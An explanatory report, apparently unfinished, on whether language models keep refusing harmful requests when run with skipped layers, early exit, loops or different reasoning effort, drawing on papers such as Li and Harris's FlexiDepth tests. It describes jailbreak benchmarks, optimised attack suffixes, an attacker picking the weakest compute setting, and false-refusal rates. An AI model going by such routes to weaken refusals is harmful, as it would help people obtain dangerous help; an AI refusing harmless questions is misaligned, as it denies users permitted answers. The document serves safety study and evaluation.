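# Does a language model stay aligned when its inference compute changes?

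## How a model's computation can vary, and what it means for alignment to hold

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Developers align a model by training it further until it behaves as they intend, for instance by answering ordinary questions and refusing to help with a bombing. They then test it, often while running it in only one way. But the same trained weights can be run with different amounts or patterns of computation, and each of these ways of running the model is a *compute setting*. For example, a provider can leave out part of the network to save money, and a user can ask for far more reasoning before the answer. Whether safe behaviour at one compute setting carries over to the others is an empirical question.

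### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and pass that vector through a stack of layers. Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta used in several of the experiments, has 32 layers. After the last layer, a final step converts the newest token's vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the software picks the next token from those probabilities.

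A layer has two parts. Attention moves information from earlier tokens to the current one, and then a small network called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms each token's vector on its own. Each part adds its result to the vector rather than replacing it. In slightly simplified notation from *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025), a vector h enters the layer, attention computes a = Attention(Norm(h)), the MLP computes m = MLP(Norm(h + a)), and the vector that leaves is h + a + m. (Norm rescales the vector.) The running total passed from layer to layer is called the *residual stream*. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that all the layers use and that does no processing itself.

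An attention layer computes a query, a key and a value from each token's vector. It compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens so far, turns the results into weights, and adds the weighted sum of the values to the current token's stream. The keys and values of past tokens never change, so the software stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them for each new token.

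This storage splits the work into two phases, described in *Optimal Scheduling Algorithms for LLM Inference* (2025). During *prefill* the model processes the whole prompt, many tokens in parallel, and fills the cache. During *decoding* it writes the answer one token at a time, and each step depends on the one before. *Accelerating Cross-Model LLM Inference via Attention Map Reuse* (2026) reports that arithmetic limits the speed of prefill, while most of the time in decoding goes to loading weights and stored keys and values from memory. The split also matters for safety, because while the model writes its answer, it has access to the request almost entirely through the keys and values from prefill. A shortcut during prefill can therefore affect the whole answer, while one during decoding can affect only the token where it happens and those that follow.

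### Why a layer can go missing

A layer only adds an update to the residual stream. *TELL-TALE* (2025) describes removing a layer as setting that update to zero, so the stream passes on unchanged. The next layer still receives a vector of the right dimension, and if the missing update was small, this vector is close to the vectors that layer received in training.

The updates often are small, or at least dispensable. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers from small open models, or swapped neighbouring ones, and found that the models kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy without any retraining. The first layer was the great exception, since deleting it wrecked the output. Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, likewise found the middle layers surprisingly alike, and some kinds of task survived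 when they skipped or reordered them. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, Csordás and colleagues found that layers in the second half change the stream much less than those in the first. When they skipped a late layer for the earlier tokens of a text, the computation on later tokens barely moved. The late layers still mattered a good deal for the token the model was predicting at that moment, where they refine the final probabilities. (Most of those measurements rest on ten school mathematics problems.)

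If a model keeps 95% of its predictions, the harm done by the other 5% depends on where they occur. A changed prediction in the middle of a recipe may only swap one adjective for another, while one at the start of a reply to a dangerous request may determine whether the model refuses or complies. *SafeDepth* (Li and Harris, 2026) cites earlier research which found that the effects of safety training can be concentrated in just the first few tokens of an answer.

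### Five ways to vary the computation

*Layer skipping* leaves out chosen layers for chosen tokens while later layers still run. A small trained component, the router, scores each token at each layer to determine whether the token goes through the layer or around it. *Mixture-of-Depths* (Raposo, Ritter and colleagues, 2024) built this into a model from the start of training. The developer fixes a capacity in advance, say one token in eight, and each routed layer processes only the tokens with the highest scores. During generation, the model can't rank a token against those it hasn't yet written, so a predictor guesses from the current token alone whether it would have been among the highest. Other methods, including FlexiDepth and DiffSkip, add routers to models that have already been trained. A token that skips a layer also leaves no keys and values there for later tokens to use, unless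 the designers keep that part of the layer running. When Li and Harris removed this safeguard from their own skipping model, its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 66.64% to 0.83%. The developer sets the overall compute budget, and the router chooses which tokens skip which layers. The user can't directly control either and usually can't tell when layers are skipped.

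With *early exit*, a model produces the next token from an intermediate layer and skips the later layers for that token. *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (Schuster, Fisch and colleagues, 2022) describes a version in which the model computes a confidence score after each layer and stops once the score passes a threshold set by the provider. The exit layer can therefore differ from token to token. Later tokens may need to attend to layers that an earlier token never reached, so the model copies the earlier token's last computed state up to those layers. A provider can also fix one exit layer for every token, for example on a phone that isn't powerful enough to run the whole model.

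*Looped models* apply the same block of layers several times, and the number of passes before the answer is the *recurrent depth*. The best-studied family is Ouro, whose smaller model runs a block of 24 layers up to four times. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (2026) explains that a small trained gate outputs a probability of stopping after each pass. Whoever runs the model can fix the depth or let the gate choose it for each token. *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026) reports that on mathematics problems, Ouro's gate selected three of the four depths, and another looped model, Huginn, used between four and seven of its sixteen. Some depths may therefore never be used in normal operation, but anyone who has downloaded the weights can select them.

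*Speculative decoding* adds a small draft model that proposes several tokens at a time. The large target model checks them all in a single pass, keeps those before the first one it rejects, and replaces that one. This saves time because decoding speed is limited by moving weights through memory, so checking five tokens takes little longer than producing one. The provider decides whether to use it, and the user notices only the faster output.

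*Reasoning budgets and effort levels* change how much a model reasons and leave its layers unchanged. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and each token of it takes computation. A reasoning budget caps the number of these tokens, while an effort level is a named setting that influences the number more loosely. Anthropic's Claude models have up to five effort levels, from low to max, and Anthropic's *Effort* documentation calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". The company sets a default level, which the developer who calls the model can override. At every level, the model decides for each request whether to reason and how much. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* notes that a sentence in the prompt asking the model to think hard, or to answer directly, can also shift this. Switching models can change the effort level too, because defaults differ.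 Claude Opus 5 defaults to high effort and Opus 5.5 to medium, so a developer who moved to the newer model without ever specifying a level dropped one level.

### Reproducing the full model, or approximating it

Much of what follows depends on whether a method is designed to produce the same output distribution as the full-depth model, which runs every layer for every token.

In speculative decoding, a draft model proposes tokens and the target model accepts or rejects them. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2022) proved that the acceptance rule makes the final text follow the target model's distribution exactly, even if the drafts are poor. If the target model alone would refuse a request 98 times in 100, the two models together would refuse it at the same rate. A change in safety under speculative decoding therefore points to a loosened acceptance rule or a faulty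 implementation.

Layer skipping and early exit only approximate the full model, and they need training to approximate it well. Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, measured how much unmodified models could skip if an oracle identified when an intermediate layer already resembled the last one. With the accuracy loss on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, held to about 5%, Llama2-7B could skip 4.69% of its layers, the newer Llama3-8B 0.18% and Qwen2-7B none. OpenAI's open 20-billion-parameter model went against the trend at 7.26%. So in most recent models, the intermediate layers do not hold a nearly finished answer that one could read off.

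Developers close the gap by training the shortcut to imitate the full model. *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (Najmuldeen and Mousavi, 2026) tests an early-exit method called Balcony, which freezes the original model and trains small added modules to match the full model's predictions. The training text is Cosmopedia, a general corpus of textbook-style writing. The procedure doesn't specifically train the exits to agree with the full model on attempts to extract bomb instructions, and a shortcut can match the full model closely on ordinary text but diverge on the rare prompts that matter for safety.

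*LayerSkip* (2024) shows why the verification step matters. It trains a model for early exit, and the exit can either answer alone, which only approximates the full model, or draft tokens for the remaining layers to verify and correct. With an exact acceptance rule, the second use gives the full model's output.

This contrast does not apply to looped models or longer reasoning, where the extra computation is meant to change the answer. A fourth pass through the layers would be pointless if it always gave the same answer as the first, as would ten thousand tokens of reasoning if they always led to the same answer as one hundred. The method itself therefore cannot guarantee that safety stays stable, and only measurement can show whether the change helps or harms it.

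### What "staying aligned" could mean

Let π_b be the model's policy at setting b, so that π_b(y | x) is the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x at that setting. The policy can vary with b even though the weights do not. Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) treat looped models this way in *Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another*, with one policy for each recurrent depth. Let R(b) be the failure rate at setting b, such as the share of harmful requests that the model answers. We can then define three standards of stability.

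The strictest criterion is *identical outputs*, which requires π_b to equal the full-depth policy for every prompt. Exact speculative decoding meets it. For approximate methods, Schuster and colleagues relaxed this to require that, with high probability, the average difference between the fast text and the full model's text stays below a chosen tolerance. They also observe that this can be needlessly strict. Two refusals in different words count as different outputs, but that difference should not matter for safety.

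*Equal failure rates* requires only that R(b) be the same at every setting. Schuster and colleagues also have a similar condition, which limits how far the fast model's risk may rise above the full model's. The weakness of equal failure rates is that two settings can each fail on 5% of requests, but on entirely different ones.

A *bounded worst-setting rate* requires the highest R(b) over all the settings in use to stay under some limit, without comparing it to the full model's rate. Identical outputs imply equal failure rates, but neither implies the bound, because a model's failure rate can be the same at every setting and still be above the limit. A model whose rates vary between 0.1% and 0.8% satisfies a 1% limit but violates both of the other standards. The bound is usually the standard that matters for deciding whether to deploy a system, while the other two are more useful for finding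 out how a shortcut changed the model.

Averages can hide a violation of it. Take two invented models with four settings each, tested on the same harmful requests:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Setting 1 | 2% | 10% |
| Setting 2 | 2% | 10% |
| Setting 3 | 3% | 10% |
| Setting 4 | 33% | 10% |
| Average over settings | 10% | 10% |
| Worst-setting rate | 33% | 10% |

The two models have the same average failure rate, but Model A answers a third of harmful requests at setting 4. Weighting the average by traffic makes this failure harder to see. If 99% of Model A's requests run at setting 1 and 1% at setting 4, its average failure rate is 2.3%, and it looks much safer than the other model.

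That figure is a fair measure for users who take whatever setting they get, but not for someone who can choose, who can send every harmful request at setting 4 and succeed 33% of the time. Trying each request at all four settings and keeping whatever works succeeds between 33% of the time, if the other settings fail only on requests that setting 4 also fails on, and 40%, if no two settings fail on the same request. For Model B, the same tactic succeeds between 10% and 40% of the time, so equal failure rates across settings don't protect against an attacker who tries them all. It therefore matters who controls the setting. An attacker can pick the worst setting directly if any caller can set the effort level, but not if a router inside the provider's servers sets it. Even then, the attacker may have some influence, because they write the tokens that the router scores.

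### How researchers score safety

The usual experiment sends the model a fixed set of harmful requests and counts the answers that give real help. AdvBench and StrongREJECT consist mainly of plain harmful requests. HarmBench also includes a standard framework for attacking models with its requests, and WildJailbreak draws on tricks that real users have tried to get past refusals. The rate of unsafe answers depends heavily on the set, so it is meaningful only when compared with other rates from the same set. Li and Harris, for example, found that the full-depth Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to 0.32% of requests from StrongREJECT, 3.77% from HarmBench and 8.33% from WildJailbreak.

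A model that refuses everything would score perfectly on all of these, so careful researchers also count false refusals. XSTest includes harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill a process on a computer, and WildJailbreak also includes harmless requests. Li and Harris's two full-depth models illustrate the trade-off between false refusals and unsafe answers. On WildJailbreak, Llama answered few harmful requests but refused 21.88% of the harmless ones, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused no harmless requests but gave unsafe answers to 52.08% of the harmful ones.

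Thousands of answers are too many for people to read, so another model judges them. Li and Harris use WildGuard, an open moderation model. Wang and colleagues use the classifier that comes with HarmBench, which labels each response harmful or not based on the response and the original harmful request. Their rate is the share of requests with a harmful label. Najmuldeen and Mousavi count a success when the HarmBench judge's score exceeds 0.5. They test 50 requests per benchmark, so changing one verdict changes their rate by two percentage points.

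Judges make mistakes, and they probably make more of them on heavily altered models. Li and Harris include a compressed Llama that keeps only 24 of its 32 layers. It fell into repetitive loops in 97.92% of its WildJailbreak responses and solved only 2.05% of the GSM8K problems, yet the judge marked 60.42% of its WildJailbreak responses unsafe. A model in that state probably gives little usable help, so a high unsafe-response rate from a badly damaged model deserves some suspicion.

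Many experiments also alter the requests to get past refusals, and the unsafe-response rate is then called the *attack success rate*. Some alterations are prompts rewritten by a person or another model. Others are optimised suffixes, which are strings of tokens added to the end of the request to make the model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing. A program searches for these strings using feedback from the model at a particular setting, so an attack built against one depth may work better or worse at another. Wang and colleagues therefore built attacks against each of four recurrent depths and tested every attack at all four. With three attack methods and four benchmarks, that made 192 combinations for each model. Their headline figure is an average over all of these combinations, so it is open to the same objection as the averages in the table above.

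Nearly all of these measurements concern refusal, which is one part of alignment. A model that refuses every harmful request may still mislead its users or cheat on a task. Evidence on such behaviour comes mostly from studies of reasoning length. For layer skipping, there is little evidence beyond TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions that Li and Harris list among their checks of general ability. Full-depth Llama scored 53.40% on it, and FlexiDepth, its layer-skipping version, scored 48.49%.

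## Skipping layers token by token

Layer skipping changes which tokens pass through which layers, and it can do this without changing the model's trained weights. In the most detailed test so far, Li and Harris found that a model that refuses dangerous requests at full depth often stops refusing them when it skips layers. Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to 8.33% of WildJailbreak's harmful requests at full depth, and to 41.67% with a layer-skipping method called FlexiDepth.

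### How mixture-of-depths routes tokens

Each routed layer in a mixture-of-depths model has its own router, which is just a vector w of trained numbers. The score of a token with vector x_i is r_i = w · x_i. If C is the layer's capacity and f_i is the update that its attention and MLP compute for token i, Raposo and colleagues define the vector that leaves the layer as

- x_i + r_i f_i, if r_i is among the C highest scores in the sequence;
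- x_i, otherwise.

A token that skips a layer keeps the vector it arrived with. Other tokens can't attend to it at that layer, since attention runs only among the tokens selected to go through. The skipped token can still get information from the layers it missed by attending, in a later layer, to tokens that went through them. A token that exits early can't do this because it skips every remaining layer.

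The score multiplies the update so that training can improve the router. If processing a token helps the model's predictions, gradient descent raises that token's score. The savings grow quickly as capacity shrinks. A layer with room for half the tokens makes a quarter of the usual comparisons, because it compares half as many queries with half as many keys. In the first experiments, the best variant routed every second layer and ran the others in full. The predictor that replaces the ranking during generation quickly reached 99% accuracy.

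### Adding routers to a finished model

Pretraining a model takes a lot of compute, so later methods add routers to an existing one. Luo, Wang and Yan (2025), in *Adaptive Layer-skipping in Pre-trained LLMs*, built FlexiDepth on Llama-3-8B-Instruct without changing its original weights. They added a router and an adapter to each of the last 16 of the model's 32 layers. The router turns a token's vector into a gate value g between 0 and 1. If g exceeds a threshold, the token goes through the layer as usual, except that g scales the MLP's update. Otherwise the token skips the layer's attention and MLP, and the adapter, a much narrower MLP, supplies a substitute update. The layer still computes the skipped token's keys and values.

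Only the routers and adapters learn, from a general collection of instructions and answers called Tulu-v2. The training loss is

L = L_lm + α · (1/T) Σ_t (Σ_l g_t,l)²

where L_lm penalises poor next-token predictions, T is the number of tokens, and g_t,l is the gate value of token t at layer l. The second term penalises tokens that use many layers, and α sets how heavily. With the default α, FlexiDepth skipped 6.25 layers on average across six benchmarks and kept 102.1% of the original model's scores. Without the adapters it kept 28.1%.

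The routers learned to use fewer layers on predictable text. Copying a paragraph took 21.95 layers per token on average, while continuing one took 30.27. Luo and colleagues also found that fixed phrases need fewer layers, and "I cannot help with that" is a fixed phrase, even if deciding to begin it may be hard. The loss doesn't account for some tokens mattering more for safety than others.

*DiffSkip* (Luo, Wang and Yan, 2025), by the same three researchers, skips MLPs but always runs attention. They had noticed that the change attention makes to a token's vector resembles the change the MLP is about to make, so DiffSkip's router uses attention's change to predict whether the MLP is worth running. As before, the original weights stay frozen, the training data is Tulu-v2, and an adapter fills in for what the token skips. With eight MLPs skipped per token, the model kept 91.3% of its benchmark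 performance.

*Router-Tuning* (He, Ge and colleagues, 2024) describes a simpler method that trains only the routers, which make up less than 0.01% of the parameters. It uses no adapter, so a skipped token passes on unchanged. The method can skip attention, MLPs or whole layers. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, skipping attention lowered the average over eight benchmarks only from 69.3 to 68.9, while skipping whole layers lowered it to 58.6.

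The benchmarks in all three papers cover knowledge, reasoning (including school mathematics) and writing. None of them tests refusals, so a developer choosing among these methods couldn't use the results to compare how they affect refusals.

### Unsafe answers and false refusals

Li and Harris ran FlexiDepth and DiffSkip on harmful requests and compared them with full-depth Llama. DiffSkip gave unsafe answers to 31.25% of the WildJailbreak requests, somewhat fewer than FlexiDepth. (The researchers saw similarly large shifts in ARM and Plan-and-Budget, two systems that vary the amount of reasoning.)

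These percentages appear to come from a test of only 96 WildJailbreak prompts, because every rate corresponds to a whole number out of 96 and the paper mentions a fixed set of 96 requests elsewhere. The counts would then be 8 unsafe answers for the full model, 40 for FlexiDepth and 30 for DiffSkip, with 95% Wilson intervals of 4.3–15.6%, 32.3–51.7% and 22.9–41.1%. Skipping layers clearly increased unsafe answers, but the test is too small to show which of the two methods is safer.

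Other benchmarks support the result. On HarmBench requests wrapped in jailbreaks written by people, the unsafe-response rate rose from 9.00% to 55.44% for FlexiDepth and 45.56% for DiffSkip. On JailbreakBench's attacks, it rose from 4.50% to 41.00% for FlexiDepth and 34.50% for DiffSkip. The HarmBench percentages are consistent with a set of 1,600 prompts, but many of those prompts probably share a template or an underlying request, so they carry less information than 1,600 unrelated prompts would.

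The rate of unsafe answers rose by fewer percentage points on plain requests than on requests disguised as, for example, a story or a role-play. On HarmBench's requests without the jailbreaks, it roughly tripled, from 3.77% to 11.95% for both methods. On StrongREJECT, FlexiDepth's rate was 1.60% against 0.32%, or about five unsafe answers in 313 instead of one, so a developer who tested the skipping model only on that benchmark would have seen almost nothing wrong.

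With both skipping methods, Llama's false refusals rose from 4.4% to 12.0% on XSTest. On WildJailbreak's harmless requests, they fell from 21.88% to 5.47% with FlexiDepth and 7.81% with DiffSkip. So Llama complied more often with elaborate prompts, harmful or not, but refused more short, harmless questions that contained an alarming word. Raising or lowering a single refusal threshold wouldn't produce that pattern.

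Skipping layers also failed to save computation on the harmful requests. Li and Harris count the matrix operations needed to process the prompt and write the complete answer. Full-depth Llama used 3.969 trillion per WildJailbreak request and FlexiDepth used 7.072 trillion, 78% more. This is because refusals are short. Full-depth Llama wrote 123 tokens on average and FlexiDepth wrote 358, so although each FlexiDepth token took less computation, there were almost three times as many. Repetitive loops explain only a little of this, since only four of FlexiDepth's 96 answers got stuck in one. On GSM8K, where both models wrote answers of similar length, FlexiDepth used about 14% less computation.

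Even that saving may not reduce waiting time. *Average-Depth Variable Execution via Request-Local Token Routing* (2026) reports that a FlexiDepth model with a milder penalty, which ran 89.18% of its layers on average, took 1.94% longer per token than the same model with every layer forced to run. Luo and colleagues had also found no real speed-up, which they attribute to the overhead of sending different tokens down different paths on a GPU.

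### Restoring layers in one phase

Li and Harris tested where the damage happens by forcing the same FlexiDepth model to run the layers it would otherwise have skipped during prefill, decoding, or both.

| Phase with all layers restored | WildJailbreak, unsafe | HarmBench, unsafe | XSTest, false refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (FlexiDepth as trained) | 41.67% | 11.9% | 12.0% |
| Decoding only | 36.4% | 13.2% | 4.8% |
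| Prefill only | 9.6% | 5.0% | 27.6% |
| Both | 7.6% | 5.0% | 7.2% |
| For comparison: original Llama | 8.33% | 3.77% | 4.40% |

Restoring prefill removed most of the unsafe answers, while restoring decoding removed few or none. The key-value cache probably explains this difference. When a prompt token skips layer 20, layer 21 receives the adapter's approximation and stores slightly inaccurate keys and values for that token. Every token of the answer then attends to them. The last prompt token also matters because its final vector determines the first token of the answer before decoding begins, and a reply that opens with "I cannot" usually stays a refusal.

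Restoring prefill alone, however, more than doubled false refusals on XSTest, to 27.6%. Some of the drop in unsafe answers may therefore come from the model refusing more requests of all kinds, so a provider couldn't solve the problem just by running the prompt at full depth and skipping layers during the answer. With both phases restored, the unsafe-response rate was low and false refusals were fairly low.

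That last condition also serves as a check on the experiment. Unsafe answers returned to about the original level when every layer ran, so skipping, rather than damage from adding FlexiDepth, caused the increase. This is expected because FlexiDepth freezes the original weights, but the check also rules out mistakes such as a different prompt format or the wrong version of the model.

Restoring a layer brings back the original computation and also takes the adapter out of the path. The adapters learned from Tulu-v2, which is mostly ordinary requests and helpful answers, so they may have learned to push the model towards answering. The unsafe answers could still come from the missing computation, from what the adapters learned, or from both. Training adapters on equal numbers of refusals and helpful answers could separate these causes. Skipping the same layers with no adapter could too, although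 it would probably wreck the model.

The restored model also doesn't quite match the original. It falsely refused 18 of XSTest's questions (7.2%), while the original falsely refused 11 (4.4%). FlexiDepth's gate may be responsible, since in the published equations it scales the MLP's update even when the layer runs.

The reported rates also can't all come from the same set of prompts. Rates of 9.6%, 36.4% and 7.6% are impossible with 96 prompts but match 24, 91 and 19 unsafe answers out of 250. The 41.67% in the top row can't come from 250 prompts. Li and Harris describe the prompts as fixed across all four conditions, but they seem to have carried that figure over from their smaller test. The gap between prefill and decoding is still clear. With 250 prompts, the intervals are 6.5–13.9% for restoring prefill and 30.7–42.5% for restoring decoding. The interval for restoring both is 4.9–11.6%,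 which includes the original model's rate. It is unclear whether restoring decoding helps at all, because FlexiDepth's own rate on the larger set is missing.

### Restoring one layer at a time

Restoring a whole phase switches on many layers, so the improvement might reflect only the extra computation. Li and Harris therefore restored one layer at a time, from layer 17 to layer 32, and left the rest of FlexiDepth's routing unchanged. On the prompts for this test, the unsafe-response rate started at 50.0%. Restoring layer 18 or layer 20 during prefill lowered it to 21.9%. Restoring layer 23 lowered it to 46.9%, and restoring layer 32 left it at 50.0%. Restoring layer 18 only during decoding had no effect. According to the paper, restoring some layers raised the rate.

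The researchers conclude that safety depends on which layers run and not only on how many. That is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The reported percentages are consistent with 32 prompts or a multiple of 32. If there were 32, the best result is a fall from 16 unsafe answers to 7, and the 95% intervals (33.6–66.4% and 11.0–38.8%) overlap. A paired comparison is fairer, since both conditions used the same prompts. At best, nine prompts went from unsafe to safe and none went the other way, which would happen by chance about once in 256 tries. But there were 48 combinations of layer and phase, so a chance result this strong is more likely to appear somewhere among them. Two nearby layers gave the same improvement, and layer 18 gave it again when restored in both phases, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Layer 23's result differs from no effect by only one prompt.

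The interventions also differ in size more than the paper accounts for. Each restoration adds one layer, but only for the tokens that would have skipped it. Luo and colleagues found that FlexiDepth sends more tokens through the first and last routed layers than through the middle ones. If nearly every token goes through layer 32 anyway, restoring it adds almost no computation, and we can infer little about what that layer does from the lack of an effect.

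### Recognising harm and refusing

A model could answer a dangerous request because it failed to detect the danger, or because it detected the danger and answered anyway. To tell these apart, Li and Harris trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a property off a model's internal vectors. They trained one for each layer, on the vector of the last prompt token, to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. At layer 16, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.946 on new prompts, which means it scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one 94.6% of the time.

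Layer 16 is the last layer before FlexiDepth's routers begin. While processing a prompt, FlexiDepth and the original Llama run identical computations up to that point, so the probe reads the same information there in both. The loss of refusals must come from what happens afterwards. Of 200 harmful prompts, 62 still registered as harmful at layer 20 but led to a harmful answer.

Running or skipping a single later layer could then change whether the model refused. One prompt asked for a fake news report about a government disaster. The model refused when it ran layer 21 but wrote the report when it skipped that layer during prefill. Another prompt asked for an exposé built on unverified online claims. The model refused when it ran layer 20 but complied when it skipped that layer. The layer-16 probe had marked both prompts as clearly harmful.

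Such reversals were rare. In the cases where two separate judges agreed, skipping one layer turned a refusal into a harmful answer for six combinations of prompt and layer, and restoring a missing layer turned one harmful answer into a refusal. Another 170 refusals didn't change. Skipping any one layer leaves most refusals unchanged, so FlexiDepth's much larger effect probably comes from skipping several at once.

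The researchers also took the layer-16 vector from a request for a tutorial on exploiting authentication flaws and inserted it into a request for a tutorial on repairing them. The model's answer began with a refusal to provide tutorials but then outlined how to find and repair the flaws. A random vector of the same size had no such effect. This single example suggests that the inserted vector carried a tendency to refuse without changing which task the model responded to.

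A probe can show that information is present, but not that the model uses it. Harmful and harmless prompts also tend to differ in vocabulary, and a classifier can reach a high score on that alone. The single-layer reversals are stronger evidence because the researchers changed the computation and saw the answer change. Li and Harris then used such interventions to train a safer router, SafeDepth.

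### Other explanations: extra training and lost capability

The comparison also includes three Router-Tuning versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and two pruned versions of Llama, each with 24 of the original 32 layers. One Llama version was pruned with ShortGPT, which permanently deletes the layers that change their input least, and the other with LaCo, which merges layers into earlier ones.

| Model | WildJailbreak, unsafe | StrongREJECT, unsafe | XSTest, false refusals | GSM8K, correct | WildJailbreak answers stuck in loops |
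|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, full depth | 8.33% | 0.32% | 4.40% | 70.36% | 0.00% |
| FlexiDepth | 41.67% | 1.60% | 12.00% | 65.66% | 4.17% |
| DiffSkip | 31.25% | 2.24% | 12.00% | 63.28% | 91.67% |
| ShortGPT | 60.42% | 73.16% | 76.80% | 2.05% | 97.92% |
| LaCo | 41.67% | 25.88% | 46.40% | 2.58% | 88.54% |
| Qwen, full depth | 52.08% | 1.92% | 4.00% | 70.74% | 0.00% |
| Router-Tuning, whole layers | 72.92% | 69.01% | 1.60% | 72.02% | 2.08% |
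| Router-Tuning, attention | 67.71% | 22.68% | 1.60% | 41.17% | 27.08% |
| Router-Tuning, MLPs | 69.79% | 23.96% | 10.80% | 73.46% | 3.12% |

Lost capability accounts for much of what happened to the pruned models. ShortGPT, the compressed Llama, produced repetitive loops that made its unsafe-response rate suspect, and LaCo is in much the same state. Both also "refuse" about half or more of XSTest's harmless questions while answering many harmful ones. Other researchers have found similar damage. In *Do Dynamic Routers Need Memory?* (2026), a related Llama model kept only 54.87% of its performance after ShortGPT removed a quarter of its parameters.

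FlexiDepth solved nearly as many mathematics problems as the original model and rarely looped, yet it gave five times as many unsafe answers on WildJailbreak. LaCo has the same WildJailbreak rate, so that rate alone reveals little about what went wrong. DiffSkip scored well on GSM8K, but over 90% of its answers ran on into repetition, which makes its result harder to interpret.

FlexiDepth doesn't always preserve capability this well. *Skip a Layer or Loop It?* (2026) reports that the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 51.1 on one test set unmodified and 2.1 with FlexiDepth. Anyone repeating the safety test on another model would first need to check that the model still works when it skips layers.

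Extra training is the more serious worry for the Router-Tuning models. All three were less safe than full-depth Qwen, and the version that skips whole layers scored 69.01% on StrongREJECT, compared with Qwen's 1.92%. But they seem to skip very little. On WildJailbreak, the MLP version's answers were about as long as full-depth Qwen's (636 and 635 tokens on average) and took slightly more matrix work (11.516 and 11.316 units). On GSM8K, the whole-layer version wrote 6% more tokens than Qwen and did 7% more work. Either these models execute nearly every layer, or the operation count includes the work they skip.

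Li and Harris's benchmark scores are odd too. When He and colleagues trained routers to skip whole layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, fell from 78.8% to 54.1%. In Li and Harris's test on Qwen, it rose from 71.18% to 76.84%. It isn't obvious how a router that can only skip computation could produce such a gain. Training other weights could, and Router-Tuning can be combined with LoRA, a method that trains small additions to a model's weights, but Li and Harris don't say they used it. *Average-Depth Variable Execution via Request-Local Token Routing* reports something similar with SkipGPT, another skipping method. SkipGPT executed 80.75% of its modules with its LoRA weights switched off and 97.44% with them on, so the added training had almost cancelled the skipping.

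If that is what happened to Qwen, the loss of refusals would reflect changed weights and not skipped layers. Earlier research showed that modest further training can weaken a model's refusals. Forcing every layer to run, as in the FlexiDepth experiment, would show whether the weights are the cause, because the unsafe answers would then remain. *Do Dynamic Routers Need Memory?* includes another useful control, a model that received the same training as the skipping models but still ran every layer. It kept 99.87% of its benchmark performance, but nobody seems to have run that control with harmful requests. Until someone does, FlexiDepth is much better evidence than Router-Tuning that skipping itself weakens refusals.

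### Where refusal sits in the network

FlexiDepth skips only layers in the second half of the model, but some evidence suggests that refusal happens in earlier layers. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) studied two pairs of models. The models in each pair had the same architecture, but only one had received safety training. They copied selected weights from the safety-trained model into the other and counted how often the hybrid refused harmful prompts. MLP weights mattered far more than attention weights. In the Llama pair, the hybrid refused 17 of 30 AdvBench prompts with all the MLPs copied and none with all the attention weights copied.

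The researchers then copied MLPs in blocks of four layers, each time adding the block that produced the most refusals. In all six searches, the first block added was the ninth to twelfth layers, which FlexiDepth never skips. The study is small, with 30 prompts per test, but it is striking that the result held across two model families.

Skipping later layers can remove refusals even if the important weights come earlier, because the two experiments measure different things. Zong and colleagues looked for the weights that safety training has to change, while Li and Harris looked for the layers that have to run. In the Llama pair, copying the first half of the safety-trained model into the model without safety training produced 18 refusals to 30 prompts from one benchmark, while copying the second half produced none. The later layers of the first hybrid had no safety training, yet they were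 evidently able to turn a signal from earlier layers into a refusal. If Llama-3-8B-Instruct works the same way, its later layers don't have to recognize harm themselves, but they must run for the model to refuse. This would also fit with the probe that could detect harmfulness at layer 16.

The pattern was less clear in the pair based on Qwen, where copying the second half worked about as well as copying the first, and better on AdvBench (18 refusals against 10). In five of the six searches, adding more blocks from the safer model reduced refusals at some point. The layers evidently depend on one another, so a ranking of single layers can't predict what happens when a router skips several.

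Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeEvo*, looked at individual neurons instead, searching for refusal circuits, which are small sets of MLP neurons that are enough to make a model refuse when all other MLP neurons are off. In models with no safety training, they found circuits containing less than 1% of the candidate neurons. Switching off one of these circuits in the base version of Llama-3-8B raised the attack success rate on HarmBench from 48.43% to 91.19%, far more than switching off the same number of random neurons did.

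When the researchers repeated the search on a single version of a model, they found different circuits that overlapped by only 26% on average. They take this to mean that refusal is redundant, so several sets of neurons can produce it. Redundancy would help explain why most refusals survived the loss of one layer, but it doesn't guarantee that they would survive a router that skips eight. It also makes a fixed list of "safety layers" that must always run seem an unreliable safeguard.

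### Models pretrained to skip

All of this evidence comes from adding skipping to models that were already trained. No one appears to have published a safety test of a model pretrained with mixture-of-depths. Raposo and colleagues measured prediction quality and speed in research models that had no refusal training to test.

The results for FlexiDepth may not carry over to a model pretrained with mixture-of-depths. Llama-3-8B-Instruct learned to refuse with all 32 layers running, and FlexiDepth added its routers later, training them on data that had little to do with refusing. A mixture-of-depths model would go through safety training with its routers already active, so it could learn to refuse while skipping layers. A provider could fall back on full depth by raising the capacity until every token went through every layer, but the model would never have been trained to run that way, so its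 refusals at that setting would need to be tested separately.

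## Answering from an intermediate layer

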